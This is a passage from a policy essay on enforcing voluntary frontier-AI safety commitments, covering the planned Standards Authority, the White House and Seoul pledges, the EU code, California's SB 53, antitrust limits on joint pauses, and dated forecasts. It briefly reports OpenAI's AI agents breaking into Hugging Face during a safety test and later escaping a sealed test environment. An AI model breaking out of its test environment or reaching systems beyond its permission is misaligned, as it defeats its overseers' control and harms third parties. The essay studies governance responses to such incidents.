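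Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body with more authority than the Forum. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

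Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted government involvement in their safety group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies now plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

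The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. These are sensible jobs, and if the authority does them well, it could pass the first two tests. But Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers.

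FINRA is a private organisation funded by its member firms, but its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act. A 1938 amendment let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator. The Act also bars nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public from doing business unless they belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to the courts. FINRA can fine or suspend even firms that would rather leave, because a firm that leaves must generally stop dealing in securities with the public.

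The AI authority could copy FINRA's rulebook, but a developer it expelled could keep selling the same models, whereas a brokerage firm expelled by FINRA loses its whole business. Suppose that holding back a model for two months would cost a developer $800 million, and that membership brings it $100 million in reputation and easier sales. The developer would do better to release the model, even if it were certain to be expelled.

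The SEC's supervision also offers some protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply that law to commission rates fixed by the exchange's members, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. A private authority whose members agreed to delay a model would not have this defence.

The White House could still approve the plan. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). But the task force's permission could not oblige a developer to join, because it has no statutory authority of its own, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

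Membership is undecided too. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably escape the first round of evaluations, though the authority could include them if their models reached a capability benchmark that it would set. Its founders could therefore decide which of their competitors face extra testing, much as GIFCT's founders once had a say over TikTok's admission. Dangerous models could go untested if the benchmark is too high, but lowering it might bring in small rivals that would struggle with the cost.

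### The 2023 White House commitments

The oldest major pledge on frontier AI is also the one researchers have examined most closely. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and would let a thief copy it. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, develop ways to label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, research social risks, and use AI for problems such as climate change.

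The commitments were loosely worded. One called for "empowering trust and safety teams", and people could easily disagree about whether a company had done that. The first version also applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so it would not have covered a signatory's new model that only matched its rivals' best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance anyway. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, supplementing their own reading with a search tool. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the question described.

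The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The 16 companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points across three questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8 points, and the other 11 companies scored nothing.

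These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven privately and still score badly. The problem is greatest for weight security, since a careful company might not want to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Some signatories also do little model development and have few weights to protect. But a company could also score a point for something it would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scores lose detail, and they recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for example six months after signing.

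The six companies with the highest scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum may not deserve credit for this, because its criteria already require members to publish safety guidelines. Members may also have earned points simply by belonging, since some of the 30 questions asked whether a company took part in a forum for sharing information. The study still shows how little outsiders could establish 17 months after the first companies signed. Companies with low scores faced no penalty, and the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments were never withdrawn.

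### Seoul and the published frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) says that each company should set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model's risks reach or exceed them. The companies also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

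METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the list showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI) had published nothing similar, though some may have done so since.

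The duty to publish was specific and anyone could check it, yet 40% of the companies missed it, and the pledge contained no penalty. The promise to stop is much harder to enforce. Each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it explains why in public. A company under pressure to release a model could therefore raise the threshold and release it without breaking its promise.

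### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the title under which President Trump published it. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

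The agreement came after a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. The four commitments respond to that kind of failure, and the companies agreed dates for them in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|
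| An internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | A plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An independent committee of the board to review compliance | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. Anyone should be able to see by New Year's Day whether a company has named an auditor, and no earlier White House pledge included this kind of outside check. The audit itself is the weak point, because it has no deadline for completion and need not be made public. The auditor will apply the company's own standards, so it could truthfully confirm that the company had met a standard that was far too low. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, whereas the FTC's staff must approve the monitor that Dentsu pays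 for.

Companies that breach the agreement face no set penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". It is still unknown whether companies that miss the December dates will face any consequences, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

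Companies could face two indirect consequences for breaking the agreement. A company that announces an audit and then does not commission one might be misleading its customers, which the FTC can punish. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force, so the agency could hardly claim ignorance. The administration could also threaten to legislate, but that threat is weak for now because Trump opposes a federal AI law. Mark Zuckerberg said the agreement was only a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open.

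### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge came from Britain in early December. Two months earlier, King Charles had invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to LaCasse.

Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. The principles also mention fairness, dignity and the environment. It isn't clear whether they bind anybody. They contain no test that a company could visibly fail, so they are a declaration, like the Voluntary Principles on child sexual exploitation. They may have some value because critics and employees can quote them back at companies.

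### The network of testing institutes

Governments have built their own alliance around testing. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members run the same tests on the same models, compare results and try to agree on methods, because two institutes can reach different conclusions about a model if they set up a test differently.

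The network has no power over companies, and most of its members have little of their own. Britain's institute tests unreleased models because developers let it. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on voluntary arrangements. In November 2026 it had no leader and was coming more closely under the White House, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026). 李 reports that some people planning the industry's standards authority doubt that CAISI has the resources to test frontier models properly.

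Members of the Global Online Safety Regulators Network have legal powers over companies, but only one member of the AI network, the EU's AI Office, has comparable powers. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in a joint statement on 22 September 2026, but the statement created no body to carry it out.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

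The Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep their models secure. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework much like the ones promised in Seoul and gives it to the AI Office. The developer also reports on each model before releasing it in the EU and, in most cases, brings in independent evaluators. It has ten days to report an incident that caused a death, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

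Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Mistral AI signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

A company that refuses to sign must still meet every duty in the Act, but it loses a convenient way to show that it complies. Signatories can rely on the code until the EU adopts formal standards, while Meta has to persuade the AI Office by other means. This gives companies a stronger reason to sign than the EU's disinformation code did, since following that code does not count as proof of compliance with the Digital Services Act. The limited loss also explains why refusing has done Meta little harm so far. The Commission's power to fine was only four months old in December 2026, and the case of Grok suggests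 that it may use the power slowly.

### California's law on safety frameworks

California went further and made publishing a framework compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

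The framework must cover many of the subjects that companies promised to address in 2023 and 2024, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and how the developer protects its unreleased model weights. Large developers in California must therefore now publish something about protecting model weights, the area where companies did worst in the study of the White House commitments, although developers can leave out details that would endanger security. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act protects employees who report certain dangers.

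SB 53 narrowly passes all three tests. The duty is specific because each company is held to the text it publishes. The attorney general can act on a breach, and incident reports and whistleblowers provide some information about what happens inside the company. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered by the framework rules and trivial for the largest. The main deterrent is therefore probably the embarrassment of being sued by the state.

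A developer can also weaken its framework, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This is still a useful safeguard, because a company can no longer abandon a promise without disclosing it. California's compute threshold is a more serious gap. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall between the two thresholds, and as training becomes more efficient, a very capable model could fall into that range.

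Private parties can't sue to enforce SB 53, but they have begun to cite it. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face incident accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, and refer to SB 53 in arguing that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Specific duty | Outside check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
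| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Running since March 2025 | None published | None published | At most, loss of access |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for early 2027 at the latest | Standards still to be written | Certified auditors, if the plan holds | Not set out |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Never withdrawn | Mostly vague | Only outside researchers | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publication deadline passed in February 2025 | To publish a framework | Anyone can see whether it exists | None |
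| Joint Commitment, 2026 | First dates fall on 31 December | To hire an auditor and set standards | An auditor the company chooses | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles | Signed in December 2026 | None | None | None |
| Network of testing institutes | Running | None for companies | Tests, mostly with the company's consent | None |
| EU code of practice, with the AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes | AI Office, independent evaluators | Up to 3% of turnover, for breaking the Act |
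| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | To publish and follow a framework | Attorney general, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |

### What the bills in Congress would add

Neither Washington pledge has a federal law behind it. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its sponsors have since revised it, and two rival proposals have appeared.

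All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how much they would demand of developers beforehand:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is leading, sets no binding federal safety standards. It would provide an outside check and a possible cost, but a company might not know in advance exactly what it had to do.
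- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This comes closest to what gives FINRA its power, because a developer without approval could not legally sell the model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, much of it would not apply until about the end of 2028.

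None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's duties could survive alongside them. By contrast, the White House (2026) proposed a framework for AI legislation that would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulator.

Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, LaCasse reports, and Bill Gates has joined those asking it for a standalone AI regulator. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

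## What the record predicts for frontier AI

If Congress let a regulator block dangerous models, American AI developers would face a kind of pressure that few online-harm alliances could apply. Reluctant companies in those alliances mostly gave way when someone outside made refusal expensive. Reasoning from their experience to AI takes three premises and a conclusion:

1. Among the online-harm alliances, power over unwilling companies came from outside the promise: from a statute, a contract governing a shared resource, or control of money.
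2. Alliances built shared tools without compulsion when members agreed on what was harmful, could recognise it cheaply and lost no competitive advantage by sharing.
3. Frontier AI developers meet these conditions for matters such as misuse reports and security flaws, but not for limits on training or release.
4. Without a law, then, AI coalitions will produce declarations and exchanges of information, but they will not restrain a developer that wants to go ahead.

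### Where power over the unwilling came from

Statutes provide the clearest cases of pressure that worked. The EU's removal orders and Ofcom's measure on intimate images got some companies to act when voluntary schemes had not. Financial pressure worked on Pornhub's owner, which acted once card processors threatened to withdraw. Contracts did less, since the IWF's licence can't make a provider block anything.

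The EU's hate speech code does not fit neatly with the premise that enforcement depends on outside power. Removal rates rose sharply at first, with no EU statute behind the code. But ministers were threatening to legislate, and a credible threat of a law should probably count as outside power, because the other signatories could not have carried it out.

Part of the premise is also true by definition, since a promise that can be broken without consequences can't count as enforcement power. The definition doesn't settle who imposes the consequences, and in these cases the alliances rarely did so themselves. Any of the nine could have expelled a careless member, but none seems to have done so publicly. The nuclear institute was more effective, but its last resort was a government regulator.

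### What companies shared without compulsion

Known CSAM meets all three conditions for sharing. The law defines it, hashes identify copies with very little effort, and no company wins customers by having a better collection of hashes. Terrorist content meets the conditions less well, and GIFCT's members could at first agree only on material from groups that the UN had already listed. Everyone agrees that grooming is harmful, but hashes cannot recognise it. Lantern, the main exchange for such cases, started only in 2023 and relies on staff to review each signal. Companies never agreed on what disinformation was, and the EU's code on it produced commitments and reports but no common list of material to remove.

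The condition about competitive loss is too narrow, because the companies that lost revenue and fought GARM were not the ones sharing definitions.

The conditions fit the cases well partly because they were drawn from those cases. Frontier AI is a fairer test because it was not among them.

### Which AI matters meet the conditions

| Matter | Do developers agree that it is harmful? | Can others recognise it cheaply? | What would a developer lose by cooperating? |
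|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and security flaws | Yes | Yes, by trying the same prompt or checking the same code | Very little |
| People trying to misuse a model | Mostly | Partly, since staff must investigate | Very little |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Partly | Only with expensive tests | Some commercial secrets |
| Delaying a release | No common threshold | Only with expensive tests | Months of sales |
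| Limiting training | No | Hardly, since training happens inside the company | Possibly its place in the race |

Developers already cooperate where they give up little by doing so. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about jailbreaks and security flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models although their leaders are on poor terms. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to hold hands for a summit photograph. Personal hostility seems to matter less than how much developers give up by cooperating.

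Joint restraint has a much worse history. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic technologies, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July 2026 senior staff at several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

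On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day, but none accepted a limit that an outsider could check. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader best, so the trailing companies have good reason to refuse.

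A developer can still restrain itself without an alliance. Fortune reported that in late September OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents again escaped a sealed test environment. However, no alliance could have stopped OpenAI from resuming.

### Antitrust law as a test

Competition law offers a separate way to test the distinction between sharing information and joint restraint. If a joint slowdown takes something from customers and a shared list of security flaws does not, we would expect lawyers and courts to treat the two differently.

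On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation, according to the article.

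These subscribers may be better placed than X was when it sued over GARM. X lost because it complained that its customers had chosen its competitors, whereas the subscribers are customers who expect a worse product. But they still have to prove an agreement, and four executives supporting the same idea on the same day is weak evidence that any of them promised anything.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

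The Trump administration was hostile to the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, because the two together could protect them from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the big companies also opposed the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

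Specialists were less suspicious but no more supportive of an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, though one was willing to consider it. Many wanted guidance instead, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another expert objected to any weighing of safety against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public.

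Felstead explains how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design, using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme could take several forms:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement to attack.
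- Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- The developers formally agree to pause. A court could treat this as competitors restricting output, which is illegal "per se", meaning that the court condemns it without considering the reasons.
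- A statute orders developers to stop at a set threshold. Most of the antitrust problem disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A private pause that passed the three tests would therefore be the easiest kind to attack in court. The companies might eventually win, but only after years of litigation with the risk of triple damages.

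Sharing information is safer but still carries some risk. ProMarket argues that even Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large firms share security findings from an advanced Anthropic model, could look like a refusal to deal with rivals outside the group. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said he wanted to be sure that AI companies were not "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

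Company lawyers have had little official guidance to rely on. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and developers' staff often say privately that their lawyers' caution is a central reason they don't cooperate more, according to Just Security. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance (Mercatus Center), and they were still working on it in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

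The law therefore separates sharing from restraint roughly where the third premise does. It also discourages some harmless sharing, so developers may share less than the online-harm cases suggest.

### Few cases, and well-known ones

Nine alliances is a small sample, and it includes only alliances that people have written about. A quiet agreement among a few hosting companies might have worked well and left no record. The nine also overlap in membership, since Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to several of them.

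Suppose the nine alliances were a random sample and none ever disciplined an unwilling member without outside help. If 28% of all alliances could do so, a sample of nine would still include no successes about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the nine overlap so much that they amount to only five independent cases, the true share could be as high as 45% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The evidence suggests that alliances with this power are unusual, but doesn't show that they are impossible. Responsible Care, which comes from a different industry, is consistent with this, but one more case changes little.

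### Few developers, and control of their chips

Only a handful of companies can build frontier models, and small groups find it easier to agree and to notice cheating. Suppose *n* developers share a market equally while they all hold back. One that cheats takes the whole market for *m* months, until the others notice and competition wipes out everyone's profits. Cheating therefore earns it *n* × *m* months of its normal profit. Holding back earns it *m* + *T* months of that profit, where *T* is how much longer the restraint would have lasted after those *m* months, so holding back is more profitable only if *T* > (*n* − 1) × *m*. If cheating takes two months to discover, four developers must expect more than six further months of restraint, whereas 20 developers must expect more than 38.

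This difference between AI and social media makes the conclusion less certain. But the calculation assumes that a lead has no lasting value. If a better model helps its developer build the next one, a two-month lead could be worth far more. The calculation also leaves out developers that never joined the agreement. The nuclear industry, which also had few companies, still needed its regulator.

Developers also depend on advanced chips and on the cloud companies that rent them out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for cloud companies to keep records of their customers, verify what they do and enforce rules against them. A cloud company that cut off a developer for breaking a safety agreement would have enforcement power. That power would come from a contract governing a shared resource, which fits the first premise, but it also means that cloud companies could restrain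 developers without a statute if they wanted to.

They have little reason to want it at present. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also develop AI models, and a joint refusal to supply a rival would risk an antitrust suit. The technology also has gaps. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen can already draw on commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Rules based on the amount of computing used in training are also easy to get round, because a model that needed 10²⁶ training operations to do something in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ if it could make many attempts.

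### Insurers and auditors

An auditor can find a breach but usually can't punish it. An insurer could find breaches and punish them by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this makes companies safer, even though insured companies have less reason to take care.

Suppose an accident would cause £50 billion of harm, and a precaution costing £15 million a year would cut its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution prevents £25 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But a developer with assets of £20 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only £10 million a year and it doesn't take it. If the law required full insurance and the insurer could tell careful developers from careless ones, careless developers would pay £25 million a year more in premiums,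 and the precaution would be worth buying. If the insurer could not tell them apart, all developers would pay the same premium, and insurance would remove the developer's remaining reason to be careful.

Trout sees considerable potential for insurers to regulate frontier AI but thinks they are unlikely to do so by default. He favours a law that would require cover for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders. He works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. If he is right, insurers would be strong outside enforcers, but only after such a law was passed.

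### Harms that have not happened, and rival states

The online-harm alliances dealt with crimes that had already happened. GIFCT's incident framework and the Christchurch Call followed a massacre, and a hash can recognise only material that someone has already found. Companies would have no earlier case or known material to work from when facing the first model that helps someone cause a pandemic. The history of these alliances is therefore very weak evidence about whether companies can jointly prevent an unprecedented disaster.

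The lack of a disaster probably makes restraint harder, since alliances and laws have tended to follow shocks. Even the White House agreement of September 2026 followed the break-in at Hugging Face. A worse incident could bring a law much faster than experience suggests.

Rivalry between states is another difference. Most governments want CSAM removed wherever it is, but they disagree about whether a slower AI industry is good for them. Amodei warns that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. Felstead reports that Anthropic has also said a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to verify that the others had stopped. An American law could slow American companies without restricting foreign ones, and fear of that makes such a law harder to pass. The conclusion covers only what to expect without a law, so it doesn't show that one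 country's law would be enough.

### How long the law took

The table compares the date when the first relevant voluntary scheme started with the date when a legal duty on the same subject began to apply.

| Subject | Voluntary scheme | Legal duty | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM in Britain | IWF, December 1996 | Online Safety Act, March 2025 | 28.3 |
| Hate speech in the EU | Code of conduct, May 2016 | DSA for the largest platforms, August 2023 | 7.2 |
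| Terrorist content in the EU | EU Internet Forum, December 2015 | Removal orders, June 2022 | 6.5 |
| Intimate images in Britain | StopNCII, 2021 | Ofcom's measure, September 2026 | About 5 |
| Detecting CSAM in Australia | Voluntary Principles, March 2020 | eSafety's standards, December 2024 | 4.8 |
| Scanning for CSAM in the EU | Global Alliance, 2012 | None by December 2026 | More than 13 |
| Scanning for CSAM in the United States | Tech Coalition, 2006 | None by December 2026 | About 20 so far |

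The median of the five completed cases is 6.5 years. Including the two unfinished cases raises it to 7.2, and leaving them out would make legislatures look quicker than they are. The figures also depend on the starting point, since counting from INHOPE in 1999 would lengthen Australia's case from 4.8 years to about 25.

The AI companies made their first commitments to the White House in July 2023, promising to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, as Wang and colleagues note. California's law took effect about two and a half years later, faster than any case in the table. The EU's duties for AI developers began sooner still, but it had proposed the AI Act before the companies made those commitments. The United States still has no comparable federal law after almost three and a half years. Counting from July 2023, one would come in spring 2028 if it took as long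 as the shortest interval in the table, in autumn 2030 if it took the median and in 2051 if it took the longest.

That range is too wide to be a forecast, but the sample supports two modest claims. A wait of three and a half years doesn't mean Congress has given up, and the interval seems to depend on what lawmakers demand. California mostly holds developers to frameworks that they write themselves. Orders to scan private messages would impose a much heavier duty, and the EU and the United States still don't have them. A law that limits training is more like a scanning order, so it will probably take longer to pass than a transparency law.

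### Predictions with dates

The probabilities below are judgements, not results of a calculation. Each prediction concerns something that outsiders should be able to check.

| Date | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | At least five of the six companies in the Joint Commitment have announced an external auditor | 80% |
| 30 June 2027 | The industry's Standards Authority for Frontier AI has started work | 60% |
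| 30 June 2027 | The federal government has not penalised any company for missing a date in the Joint Commitment | 95% |
| 31 December 2027 | The Frontier Model Forum is sharing information with at least one company outside its membership | 65% |
| 31 December 2027 | The Justice Department and the FTC have published guidelines that discuss cooperation on AI safety or security | 50% |
| 31 December 2027 | No rival frontier developers have made a binding agreement to limit training or delay releases, except under a law or government order | 95% |
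| 31 December 2028 | Congress has passed a law that lets the government block the release of a frontier model | 35% |

The Standards Authority could start on time and still have little power. 李 reports that someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubts such bodies necessarily solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by founding a new organisation.

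The conclusion would be wrong if a private agreement held back a reluctant developer for even three months without the backing of a law, cloud supplier or insurer. If the Forum's sharing shrank instead of spreading, the second and third premises would seem to overstate what companies do willingly. A federal law before spring 2028 would come faster than in any completed case in the comparison, which would suggest that online harms are a poor guide to the politics of AI.
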